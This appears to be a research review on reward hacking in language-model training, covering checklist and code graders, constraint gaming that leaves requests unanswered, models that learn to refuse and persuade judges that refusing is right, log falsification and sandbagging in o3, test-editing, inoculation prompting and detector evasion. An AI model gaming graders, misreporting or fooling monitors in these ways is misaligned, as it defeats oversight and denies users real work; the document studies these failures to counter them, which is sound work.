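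With this training, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct rose from 78.1 to 84.1 percent on InFoBench, which measures how many of a request's requirements a response meets. It also gained about 4 points on FollowBench, counting only responses that met every constraint, and 3 points on Arena-Hard, a test of general helpfulness. When the same judge scored whole responses with nearly the same prompt but no checklist, training lowered the InFoBench score to 76.1. Both versions used the same judge and source of requests, so the difference probably came from how the grader broke down each request.

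*VERIF* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2025) uses two graders for reinforcement learning. Code checks length, format and keywords, a reasoning model judges everything else, and the reward is the average of their scores. In a preliminary test, each grader picked the better of two responses. When the worse response broke a rule about length, format or keywords, code was right 60.6 percent of the time and the reasoning model 31.5 percent. When the fault was in style or content, code was right 13.2 percent of the time and the reasoning model 48.1 percent.

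The researchers trained Tülu 3 SFT, which had only been through supervised tuning, and a small reasoning model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. IFEval consists of prompts with requirements that a program can check, and SysBench tests whether a model follows its system prompt.

| Model | Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 SFT | IFEval, strict | 68.4% | 84.5% |
| Tülu 3 SFT | SysBench | 33.2% | 54.7% |
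| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | IFEval, strict | 59.9% | 75.6% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | SysBench | 16.9% | 26.5% |

The training data contained only single requests in English, yet both models also improved in longer conversations and other languages. They mostly kept their general skills. So if a disposition to satisfy graders can carry over to new tasks, a disposition to comply with requests can too.

Dash, Clavier and colleagues (2026), in *Soft-SVeRL*, raised IFEval scores by up to 11.1 points using only a language model's verdicts as the reward. The reward is the share of checklist items that a response satisfies. For example, if a prompt specifies a layout to use, a city to name and a word to avoid, a response that meets two of these requirements earns 2/3.

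Partial credit gives a model something to learn from when full success is rare, but it can also change which action scores best. Suppose a model can play safe and meet two requirements every time, or attempt all three, which works 40 percent of the time and otherwise meets only one. The attempt is worth

$$0.4\times1+0.6\times\tfrac{1}{3}=0.6,$$

which is less than 2/3. Under an all-or-nothing score the attempt would be worth 0.4 and playing safe would be worth nothing. The instruction is the same in both cases, but a model trained for the score would treat it differently.

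### Constraints met and requests unanswered

Many compliance checks cover only what a program can measure. *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (Yoon, Seo et al., 2026) divides an instruction into a request, such as a question to answer, and constraints on the form of the response. IFBench, a widely used benchmark, scores only the constraints. On one of its prompts, which required exactly five numbers, DeepSeek V4 Pro replied with "No." and the digits 0 to 4. The reply got full credit for the constraint, but judges rated it 2 out of 10. The model's answer to the same request without the constraint scored 9.33.

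All the frontier models in that comparison answered well without constraints and worse with them, and those that met the most constraints lost the most quality. Some loss is natural, since a constraint can rule out the best answer. To measure the effect of training, the researchers trained three small models on about 95,000 prompts, rewarding them for the share of constraints they met. They trained two of the models both with and without reasoning. On average, constraint satisfaction on IFBench rose from 26.98 to 44.93 percent, while quality fell from 4.51 to 2.96 out of 10. Quality fell by 1.26 points even on prompts where the model had already met the constraints before training, so newly met constraints can't explain all of the loss.

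These models learned to read instructions more carefully, but only the part that affected their scores. Write $u$ for the request, $c$ for the constraints and $y$ for the response. Bayes' rule gives

$$\log p(y\mid u,c)=\log p(c\mid y,u)+\log p(y\mid u)-\log p(c\mid u).$$

The first term on the right depends on whether the response meets the constraints, which the program checks. The second depends on how plausible the response is as an answer to the request alone, and the reward has no term for this. The last term is the same for every response.

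The researchers' remedy, CALIF, adds a substitute for the missing term. It uses the model as it was before this training to calculate $\ell$, the average log-probability per token of a response given only the request. Simply rewarding a high $\ell$ failed. One model learned to repeat predictable phrases, and its quality score fell from 3.98 to 1.91. CALIF therefore sets limits. Before training, the model writes one response with the constraints and one without, and their values, $\ell_0$ and $\ell_1$, mark the ends of an acceptable range. If $v$ is the share of constraints met and $\ell_0\le\ell_1$, the reward is

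$$r=\begin{cases}v & \ell<\ell_0\\ v+\alpha\,\mathbf 1[v>0] & \ell_0\le\ell\le\ell_1\\ 0 & \ell>\ell_1.\end{cases}$$

The researchers set the bonus $\alpha$ at 0.1. GRPO rescales the scores within each group, so even a small bonus can produce large advantages. If all eight rollouts meet the constraints but only four fall in the range, with the other four below it, the scores are 1.1 and 1.0. The mean is 1.05 and the standard deviation is 0.05, so the advantages are +1 and −1, as large as they would be if half the rollouts failed the task. This may explain why quality held up with every bonus the researchers tried, from 0.001 to 1.

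With CALIF, constraint satisfaction averaged 34.64 percent and quality averaged 4.59. CALIF kept the answers useful but gave up more than half of the gain in constraint satisfaction. On three other, rubric-based benchmarks, it improved on the original models in 40 of 45 comparisons, compared with 14 for training on constraints alone. The quality scores come from GPT-5.6 Sol, a model judge with its own biases, but the drop from 4.51 to 2.96 is large and the collapsed responses are plainly poor. CALIF works by repairing the grader, so the model's good behaviour still depends on how well the score represents the request.

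### Judges that a model can win over

A judge that reads the whole instruction can notice an unanswered request, but a model may learn to mislead the judge. In early experiments for *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models*, models sometimes wrote an overview of a response instead of the response. The researchers added a heavily weighted question to every checklist that covered, among other things, whether the response directly addresses the request.

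*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports a more extreme case. The researchers trained small models against judges that had been trained to imitate a larger model's ratings. The rating instructions stressed precise instruction-following and included a rule against responses written to manipulate the score. When the judges gave a score immediately, the small models' training scores kept rising while the larger model's ratings of them began to fall. Judges that reasoned before scoring seemed to solve the problem, because the larger model rated the models trained against them very highly.

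When the researchers read the responses, they found that the models had learned to refuse the request and persuade the judge that refusing was right. This also worked on a judge that was not used in training, and one 8-billion-parameter model won about 90 percent of its comparisons with Gemini 2.0 Flash on a creative writing test. Training favoured refusal even though these judges read the request and their scale gave credit for following it.

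Dash and colleagues also let a model grade its own responses. Because the same weights produce the response and the verdict, the model can raise its score by responding better or by grading more leniently. Without safeguards, the measured reward rose while the IFEval score fell from 73.9 to 55.1 percent in 400 steps, as would happen if the model approved nearly every response. Training the model on labelled verdicts and penalising indiscriminate approval reduced the problem.

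### Reasoning training and obedience

Compliance training also has to survive alongside training on mathematics and code, where the score usually depends on the answer alone. Fu, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Reasoning, Losing Control*, tested this with MathIF, a benchmark of 420 mathematics problems with one to three added requirements, such as answering in Chinese or avoiding commas. The best of 23 reasoning models met every requirement on only 50.71 percent of the problems. The researchers also trained four models themselves. The largest loss of obedience was in Qwen2.5-7B:

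| Training | Met every requirement | Mathematics score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15.95% | 13.59% |
| Imitating another model's reasoning | 7.86% | 23.10% |
| Imitation, then reinforcement learning | 7.62% | 32.82% |
| Reinforcement learning alone | 10.48% | 28.39% |
| The same, with a small reward for marking off the reasoning | 14.52% | 24.80% |

Imitation lowered scores more than reinforcement learning did, although it involves no grader. On the other three models, reinforcement learning alone lowered the score by two to eight problems out of 420, which could easily be chance. The training problems were ordinary mathematics, so the models had no opportunity to earn reward by defying a user.

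Longer reasoning seems to explain part of the loss. When the researchers limited a small reasoning model to about 1,000 tokens during further training, the share of problems on which it met every requirement rose from 17.14 to 19.05 percent. With a limit of about 8,000 tokens, the share fell to 14.29 percent. Repeating the requirements at the end of the reasoning raised Qwen3-32B's share from 43.81 to 59.29 percent, though it solved fewer problems. This improvement suggests that the model had lost track of the requirements, since a reminder would probably have done little if the model was ignoring them because they didn't affect its score.

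Later studies give mixed results. In *The Reasoning Trap* (2025), reinforcement learning on reasoning lowered Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's IFEval score only from 62.4 to 59.8. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), a model that had learned to reason in Greek still did so 98.22 percent of the time after a short training run that didn't reward it for using Greek. Models comply much less often when the instruction concerns the reasoning itself. *ReasonIF* (2025) found that even the best open model it tested followed such instructions less than 25 percent of the time.

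One possible reason is that a single score for a whole attempt doesn't show where the reasoning went wrong. *Training LLMs to Follow Reasoning Instructions with Minimal Edits* (2026) proposes finding the first place where the reasoning violates an instruction and training the model on a correction there. This improved compliance and largely preserved the model's other skills.

A September 2026 experiment comes closer to a conflict between a grader and a user. In *Learned Reporting Preferences in RLVR Can Conflict with the Current Request*, Chang, Zhang and Wu (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on school mathematics for only 100 steps. The prompts asked for the final answer in a box, where the grader looked for it. The researchers then asked for the answer after four hash signs instead. The original model had done this 95.45 percent of the time. In four of five training runs, that rate fell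 by 35 to 74 percentage points, and almost every response without the requested format used the box. In the fifth run, the rate rose by 2.5 points.

The instruction matched what the grader rewarded throughout this training. But every prompt asked for a box, so a model that always used boxes earned the same reward as one that read the request. Training reinforces reading an instruction only if the instruction and the grading criteria vary together, as they do when each prompt has its own checklist.

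By contrast, models trained on hash signs still used boxes when asked in at least 99.55 percent of responses, perhaps because Qwen was already very familiar with boxed answers. The failure of models trained on boxes to switch formats when asked therefore looks more like a habit than a considered preference for the old grader, though the experiment didn't test what the model believed about its score.

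*RAIN-Merging*, from February 2026, still describes a tension between reasoning and strict instruction-following in real applications. However, most of these training experiments used open models of no more than 8 billion parameters and one narrow kind of task. The results show that reasoning training can erode obedience, but not how much it does so in the commercial models most people use, which probably get far more varied compliance training.

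### Metagaming before and after safety training

Safety training could remove the disposition to follow graders even if compliance training leaves it in place. OpenAI compared the late o3 checkpoint, from before any safety training, with the released model on three of its alignment tests. The figures are the shares of attempts in which a monitor found metagaming:

| Test | Late checkpoint | Released o3 |
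|---|---|---|
| Impossible coding task | 62.1% | 58.3% |
| Log Falsification | 54.9% | 2.7% |
| Sandbagging test | 23.5% | 54.5% |

On Log Falsification, the share of attempts with a misaligned action also fell, from 95.2 to 0.7 percent. The model may have learned to report true readings for good reasons, or it may still be working out what earns reward but no longer writing this down. OpenAI's researchers say they can't yet tell which.

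The improvement in behaviour doesn't show that a model has stopped tracking its grader. If safety training rewards honest records, a model that simply tracks its grader can infer from a prompt of this kind that honesty will be rewarded, and it would stop falsifying logs too. The researchers point out that such a model could get through safety training without changing its basic approach. When it guesses wrongly about what a task rewards, correcting the guess may be easier than learning to reason from the user's interests.

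The other two tests suggest that the disposition wasn't completely removed. Metagaming hardly changed on the impossible coding task and more than doubled on the sandbagging test, where misaligned actions also rose from 1.7 to 10.8 percent. The released model still wrote about oversight in more than half of its attempts on both tests, so it doesn't seem to have learned a general habit of concealment either. The effects of safety training may have varied by situation, depending on what the training covered. Metagaming is also distinct from reward-seeking, so a rise in one is only indirect evidence about the other.

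Later graded training may also undo some of the effect. When OpenAI's researchers gave safety-trained models further capabilities training, the models reasoned more about the reward process. The researchers have not studied this in depth, so it is unclear how large or general the increase is. If it is general, developers can't do safety training once and assume that its effect will survive more training on hard tasks.

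Changing a released model's beliefs about its grader would help distinguish between the two explanations for Log Falsification. If the model came to believe that the grader rewards false logs, it should still keep honest logs if it is committed to accurate records, but falsify them if it is disposed to follow the grader. Højmark and colleagues' method could create this belief, but they used it only on o3 checkpoints from before safety training.

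Penalising the reasoning directly is risky because a model might learn to avoid detection instead of abandoning the reasoning, and a monitor would flag fewer cases either way. OpenAI's researchers are therefore checking new detection methods against models' written metagaming while they can still read it.

### Instructions as evidence of what people value

A model can treat instructions as evidence of what people want without trying to satisfy a grader. In October 2026, OpenAI revised its Model Spec, the public document that describes how it wants its models to behave. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need to understand people's intentions and values, not just interpret specific instructions. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), the company calls "faithfulness to human intent" the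 foundation of the approach. A new part of the document explains how conversations, memories and other context should inform a model's understanding of what people want. Users direct the model's work within limits set by OpenAI and each application's developers.

Let $V$ stand for what the person values and $U_V(a)$ for how well action $a$ serves it. Ignoring those limits, an agent with this aim would choose

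$$\arg\max_a\sum_V P(V\mid x,o)\,U_V(a).$$

This has the same form as the expected-grade rule, with values in place of tests. Both agents use the instruction to infer something it doesn't fully state, and both may depart from its wording. Doing so is therefore not in itself a sign of reward-seeking.

The two agents differ in how they use other evidence. Suppose a user asks for a summary of a report for a company's board. Earlier conversations show that the board members read on their phones, and a stray file shows that an automated judge gives high marks to long documents with many headings. An agent that serves the user would write a short summary, because the judge's preferences give it no reason to think that the board wants more to read. An agent that serves the grader would write a long summary with many headings, and could defend it as thorough.

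Misconduct is also harder to recognise when a model is free to interpret its instructions. A model that may depart from the wording of a request to serve the user's intentions can present a shortcut as good judgement, as some coding agents did when they disabled checks and called it "pragmatic". A reviewer then has to decide whether the user would have endorsed the model's inference, which is much harder than spotting a departure from explicit wording, such as a missed word count.

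Revising the document also doesn't change how a model behaves. OpenAI said its current models don't yet fully reflect the new Spec and that it is exploring training methods to help them internalise its principles, according to *OpenAI更新《模型规范》* (2026), a report by the Chinese news site 凤凰网 that cites Reuters. If those methods score responses for agreement with the Spec, the reward will again depend on how a grader interprets the request, and also on how the grader interprets the Spec.

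The choice of training cases would then matter a good deal. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) criticises many of the new spec's examples for having overdetermined answers, which don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases. Training tasks in which the grader rewards what the user wants have the same weakness.

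## Rewriting the instruction to match the grader

When a grader rewards something the instruction forbids, a developer can repair the grader or change the instruction. Inoculation prompting changes the instruction so that it permits or even requests the unwanted behaviour during training. The developer removes that text before deployment.

The technique also tests the argument about grader authority. If the prompt permits the shortcut, a model that takes it is no longer disregarding its instructions. The model should then learn less disregard for instructions, even though the task, the grader and the score stay the same.

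### One task under three prompts

Take the earlier ImpossibleBench task with the wrong test, where one rollout in eight passes by editing it. That rollout gets an advantage of +2.65 whatever the prompt says about tests, but the prompt changes what the edit amounts to:

| Line in the prompt | What the rewarded rollout did | What the reward can reinforce |
|---|---|---|
| "Do not change the tests." | Broke an explicit rule in order to pass | Editing tests, and putting the grader above the user |
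| Nothing about tests | Took a liberty the user probably wouldn't want | Editing tests, and doing whatever passes without asking |
| "You may change the tests to make them pass." | Used a permission | Editing tests, and acting on what the prompt allows |

When the prompt permits editing the tests, the instruction and the grader no longer conflict. A model that follows instructions can then pass as often as one that follows the grader, so training no longer selects against the intended motive, but it doesn't select for it either. A reward-seeker would also edit the tests, and it might learn that such edits are rewarded only when the prompt allows them. Both models could then leave tests alone once the permission is removed, so that behaviour doesn't show which of them training has produced.

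Permission also makes the shortcut more common during training. If six of eight rollouts edit the test, each edit gets an advantage of only +0.58, but six rollouts receive it, and the two that leave the test alone get −1.73.

### Learning from hard-coded answers

Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, tried the technique with supervised finetuning. In their main experiment, they trained Qwen-2-7B on short Python problems, each with one visible test and an answer that hacked it. For example, one problem asked for a function that finds the smallest prime divisor, the test used the number 10, and the answer just returned 2. The inoculated data had the same answers, but each prompt also asked for code that would work only on the given test.

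The researchers then removed that request and checked the model's new programs against the visible test and two hidden ones. Inoculated models hard-coded less and solved more problems than models trained on the unaltered prompts. Models trained with two of the four inoculation prompts also solved more than the original model. The researchers think the hacked answers still taught the model Python syntax and how to follow the format. Irrelevant additions, such as an instruction to avoid C#, helped much less.

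Inoculation also worked in three other settings. It made a model less likely to assume that restaurant reviews mentioning ambience are favourable, less likely to agree with a user's wrong answer in mathematics, and less abusive after training on rude Reddit replies. But small changes in wording could make it much less effective. Telling the mathematics model to "behave" as if the user's solution were correct worked well, while telling it to "respond" that way worked poorly.

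Prompts that drew out more of the unwanted behaviour before training usually gave better protection, with correlations between 0.57 and 0.90 in four of the five cases tested. The exception was the Qwen model in the main experiment. It had not been trained to follow instructions, so none of the prompts made it hack before training, but some still protected it.

Inoculation made two of the six tested models more likely to misbehave when prompted to. Its protection also seemed to weaken with longer training. The experiments show that a prompt can change what a model learns from an example, but they used supervised finetuning, which involves no score, so they leave open whether a prompt can also change what a model learns from a reward.

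### Permission during reinforcement learning

MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic tested this in *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL*. Their models could pass coding tasks by cheating, for example by ending the program with a success code before the tests ran. Models that learned to cheat also misbehaved in ways training had never rewarded, such as sabotaging safety research and pretending to be aligned. Researchers call this spread from a narrow bad habit "emergent misalignment".

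*Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) reports that when the prompt presented hacking as acceptable, the models still learned to hack, but their wider misbehaviour fell by 75 to 90 percent. When the prompt told them not to hack, they took longer to start but ended up more misaligned. This order fits the table of prompts, with the most harm where the rewarded act was most clearly disobedient.

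Jose and Stastny found the same benefit in an independent experiment with Llama-3.3-70B. They used 103 coding problems with incorrect tests and a system prompt that described two ways to cheat. One inoculation prompt said that passing the tests was the only goal and that reward hacking counted as aligned behaviour in this case. They then placed the models in situations where they could, for instance, blackmail someone to stop a monitoring system or frame a colleague for breaking financial rules. Models that learned to hack with inoculation scored about the same for misalignment as models that never learned to hack, while models that learned to hack without it scored higher.

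The benefit did not appear everywhere. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom tested four open models at the UK AI Security Institute. In one set of runs, the prompt explained the hacks and asked the models not to use them. All four still learned to hack under most settings, but the wider misalignment was inconsistent. The most misaligned of these runs had overall misalignment rates between 4.0 and 6.4 percent, with much of the misalignment coming from the test about framing a colleague.

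When Golechha and colleagues tried inoculation, the prompt that asked the model to hack produced the highest average misalignment, the reverse of Anthropic's result. After a reader pointed this out, they agreed that low rates and wide error bars made it hard to conclude much. The low rates also left little misalignment for inoculation to prevent.

These experiments measured blackmail, sabotage and similar misconduct. They didn't directly measure whether a model follows its grader over its user on an ordinary task, so they support the argument only if disregard for instructions generalises along with the other misbehaviour.

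### Why changing the prompt might work

One explanation is that a permitted hack isn't disobedient, so rewarding it doesn't teach disobedience. Another is that text written by people often links cheating with other bad conduct, so rewarding a forbidden cheat may strengthen the model's persona, or character, as a cheat in general, while rewarding a permitted one strengthens its persona as a cooperative assistant.

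A third explanation, which Wichers and colleagues argue for, is that the model has less to learn if the prompt already makes it hack. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), whose paper is also called *Inoculation Prompting*, similarly suggest that when a behaviour is expected, training puts less pressure on the model to change its behaviour in every context.

A small calculation shows how absorption could work. Let $b$ be the log-odds that a model edits a test without any added prompt, and $b+m$ the log-odds with it. A reward for editing pushes $b$ and $m$ equally, because both contribute to the log-odds in the same way. Suppose $b$ starts at −4.6, which is a 1 percent chance, and training continues until the model edits the test in 99 percent of rollouts, or +4.6. If the learning rates are equal, the results are:

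| Prompt added during training | Editing rate with it, before training | Editing rate without it, after training |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 99% |
| Meaningless string | 1% | 50% |
| Permission | 50% | 9% |
| Strong request | 90% | 3% |

With the permission, the log-odds only have to rise from 0 to 4.6. Half of that rise goes into $b$, which ends at −2.3, a probability of about 9 percent. A prompt that elicits more editing before training leaves the model less to learn, which matches the correlations that Wichers and colleagues found. Even a meaningless string takes half of the update, because the model can associate the editing with the string.

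Riché and Warncke, in *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results*, found this last effect in real models. Training with fixed, arbitrary prompts could stop a learned trait from appearing when the prompt was absent. They call this "conditionalization", and it can suppress useful traits as well as harmful ones. Rephrasing the inoculation prompt across examples made the wanted traits generalise again, but the unwanted ones also partly returned.

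The prompt's meaning still matters, because the instruction about C# was also a fixed prompt and gave much less protection than a request to hack. Tan and colleagues also trained a model on answers that were all in Spanish and in capital letters. When the training prompt said that the model always speaks Spanish, the model later answered in English but kept the capitals. If the model had simply linked the whole behaviour to the presence of a prompt, both traits would have been suppressed. Speaking Spanish involves no disobedience or bad character, so absorption can work without either.

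Inoculation can work without a prompt that makes the behaviour sound acceptable. Tan and colleagues reduced emergent misalignment from insecure code by telling the model during training that it was a malicious, evil assistant. Jose and Stastny's earlier experiment with synthetic documents also showed that persuading a model that hacking is acceptable isn't necessarily enough.

The prompt that forbade hacking is the best evidence that disobedience or persona matters as well. Absorption alone does not obviously explain why a model that hacks despite a prohibition would also become more willing to sabotage research. But the effect may depend on reinforcement learning. In earlier supervised experiments, Jose found that prompts condemning the hacks did not make models more misaligned, perhaps because the models were imitating hacks they had not chosen.

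*Mitigating Reward Hacking via Task Representations* penalizes the model during training when its predictions for the words of the prompt drift from those of the original model, while leaving the response free to change. This kept hacking below 3 percent on three tasks where ordinary training produced rates of up to 100 percent, and accuracy stayed the same or improved. Models in these experiments therefore seem to learn hacking partly by representing the prompt differently. This fits the idea that training changes how a model reads its instructions, although the changed representation need not contain any thought about a grader.

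### Sampling under one prompt and training under another

Permission has an obvious cost, which is that the model hacks more while it trains. Azarbal and colleagues proposed a way round this called recontextualization. As Dubiński and colleagues describe it, the model first produces its attempts under a prompt that discourages misbehaviour. Training then treats those attempts as though the model had produced them under a prompt that permits it. Let $x^-$ be the discouraging prompt and $x^+$ the permissive one. The two methods differ only in where the rollout $y$ comes from:

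$$\text{inoculation: } y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x^+),\qquad \text{recontextualization: } y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x^-).$$

Both then use the score to adjust $\log\pi(y\mid x^+)$. Most attempts under $x^-$ are honest, so recontextualization can teach a model to behave well even when its instructions would allow a hack.

Mallen, who also worked on the paper by Wichers and colleagues, doubts that a discouraging prompt protects as well as a permissive one against the hacks that do occur. When a model hacks under a permissive prompt, the permission is probably one of the causes. Rewarding the hack then strengthens the connection between permission and hacking, so removing the permission removes much of the hacking. A hack that occurs under a discouraging prompt must have some other cause.

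Suppose a model would hard-code answers under the permissive prompt but replaces the test program under the discouraging one. Pairing that rollout with the permissive prompt afterwards doesn't explain the hack, because that prompt never made it likely. In the calculation above, $m$ would start near zero for this hack, so the result would be closer to the row for the meaningless string. Mallen suggests keeping only rollouts that the model would also have been fairly likely to produce under the permissive prompt.

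A researcher working on recontextualization agreed that it might be counterproductive in some situations and gave another reason. A model that hacks despite instructions not to may write in its reasoning that it knows it shouldn't do this but will anyway, and training on such reasoning could do harm whatever prompt accompanies it. The researcher also noted that the method's measured effects had so far been positive.

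In a related experiment, MacDiarmid and colleagues took finished episodes, rewrote the prompts to say that hacking was fine, and finetuned a model on the rewritten episodes. The model still became misaligned, especially on tasks where it acted as an agent. This supports Mallen's view that the source of a rollout matters, but it isn't a direct test of recontextualization during reinforcement learning because they used supervised finetuning.

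### How specific the permission must be

Mallen's account may also explain a disagreement about wording. Wichers and colleagues got their best results from prompts that closely described the unwanted behaviour. Jose and Stastny cite earlier work by Jose that found complex traits needed specific prompts. In that work, a short request to reward hack did little against subtle, realistic hacks, and the prompt that succeeded was close to the one used to generate the training data. Anthropic, by contrast, found that general permissions worked during reinforcement learning.

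In supervised finetuning, someone else has written the hacks, so a general permission to hack may not explain them. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its hacks after reading the permission, so even a vague permission can help cause them. If this is right, developers using reinforcement learning don't have to predict each hack, but they do need a prompt that influences the model's behaviour.

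### Misbehaviour that waits for a trigger

A model that has learned to misbehave only when a certain prompt is present can pass every test that leaves the prompt out. Dubiński and colleagues call this "conditional misalignment" and found that cues quite unlike the original prompt could also trigger the misbehavior.

In one experiment, they finetuned GPT-4.1 on data that had previously taught models to adopt the persona of Hitler when a question came with a particular formatting instruction. The inoculation prompt told the model to adopt an unexpected character when roleplaying. The researchers kept the formatting instruction and asked the finished models for their name:

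| System prompt when asking | Claimed to be Hitler |
|---|---|
| None, model trained without inoculation | 31% |
| None, inoculated model | Never, or in at most 1% of answers, for most runs |
| The inoculation prompt | Nearly 100% |
| An instruction to be funny when roleplaying | From 0 to 90%, depending on the run |
| An instruction never to adopt unexpected characters | A substantial share |

The last row is the most troubling for coding agents. If reward hacking behaved the same way, a user who wrote "do not tamper with the tests" might bring back the tampering that the agent learned when its training prompt permitted it. Dubiński and colleagues did not test this, and their results varied a good deal. With a different inoculation prompt, the persona returned only under wording very close to that prompt.

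Their experiments all used supervised finetuning, but some imitated features of reinforcement learning. When GPT-4.1 learned to give false trivia answers from its own outputs, repeating the inoculation prompt afterward led to misaligned answers 11.6 percent of the time, compared with 21.6 percent when it learned from another model's outputs. Benign or opposite prompts no longer triggered misaligned answers when it learned from its own outputs. DeepSeek-V3.1 gave misaligned answers under the inoculation prompt 6.3 percent of the time after training on bare answers and 3.1 percent after training on answers with reasoning. Reinforcement learning normally uses a model's own outputs, often with reasoning, so the problem may be smaller there, although it did not disappear in either experiment.

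Other countermeasures share this weakness with inoculation. When Dubiński and colleagues diluted insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations, the models looked well behaved on standard questions. But GPT-4o trained on one part insecure code to four parts conversation gave misaligned answers 22.3 percent of the time when a system prompt asked for answers in the form of a Python string. After Anthropic's models had learned to hack, safety training removed their misalignment in chat-like tests, but up to 70 percent of it remained in some agentic tests.

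Anthropic already uses inoculation. According to *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026), the company's risk reports describe its use for Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview. The paper uses an invented word as the inoculation label. It also discusses a password-locked version, which ties the permission to a special token that the developer can block once the model is in use.

### Penalties, filters and repaired graders

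*Mitigating Reward Hacking with RL Training Interventions*, an ICLR 2026 paper, compares inoculation with methods that act on the reward, using Qwen3-4B, a small open model. *Steering RL Training* describes the coding experiments in more detail. The prompt mentions that a function called `run_tests()` will evaluate the answer, and a flaw lets the model replace this function with its own. The prompt neither forbids nor suggests doing so. The flaw lets incorrect solutions pass, but correct solutions always pass too, so the model never has to choose between serving the user and scoring well.

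The untrained model hacked or tried to in only 0.09 percent of attempts, but every training run without a countermeasure discovered the flaw, typically within 80 to 100 steps. The researchers then tried penalising attempts that a detector flagged as hacks, or leaving them out of the update. They trained three runs of each kind:

| Training | Hacking afterwards |
|---|---|
| Flawed grader, no countermeasure | 79% |
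| Repaired grader | About 0% |
| Penalty, perfect detector | About 0% |
| Flagged attempts left out, perfect detector | 0.9% |
| Penalty, detector with 90% accuracy | 15% on average, from one run that learned to hack |
| Inoculation | From low rates to nearly complete hacking |

Both methods with a perfect detector also produced models that coded better than those trained with the repaired grader, which surprised the researchers. Inoculation gave only modest protection, and the prompt that explained the exact flaw protected best but reduced coding ability the most. The modest protection doesn't contradict Anthropic's result, because the Qwen experiments measured whether hacking persisted, while MacDiarmid and colleagues measured the misbehaviour that accompanied it.

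Other experiments had similar results. In *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026), inoculated models still hacked in 23 to 45 percent of coding attempts, depending on the system prompt. Without a countermeasure, the rate was 49.8 percent under the training prompt. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), inoculation nearly eliminated hacking once the researchers removed the prompt. But the model's ability to do the real task was better preserved by penalties, and by removing hacked examples from the supervised data before reinforcement learning began.

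Penalties need a detector, which can be wrong. In the Qwen experiments, the penalty equalled the reward for a correct answer, so a hack that was caught earned nothing. If the detector catches 90 percent of hacks, a hack earns 0.1 on average. If the model's average score on a hard problem is only 0.05, hacking still earns more than average and training reinforces it. A larger penalty would fix this but risks punishing more of the model's honest work by mistake. A model can also learn to fool the detector. In one run where the model learned to hack, its answers grew longer, and the language-model judge was less accurate on long answers.

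Repairing the grader removes the reward for the shortcut, so it protects against both the habit and any other behaviour the habit might bring with it. It also lets developers keep the instruction they want models to follow. But someone has to find the flaw first, and a repair can introduce new errors, as the survey by Gupta and Joshi showed. Inoculation needs only a description of the unwanted behaviour, so it is most useful for flaws that developers suspect but haven't located. In the Qwen experiments, where the flaw was already known, fixing it worked more reliably than permitting the model to exploit it.
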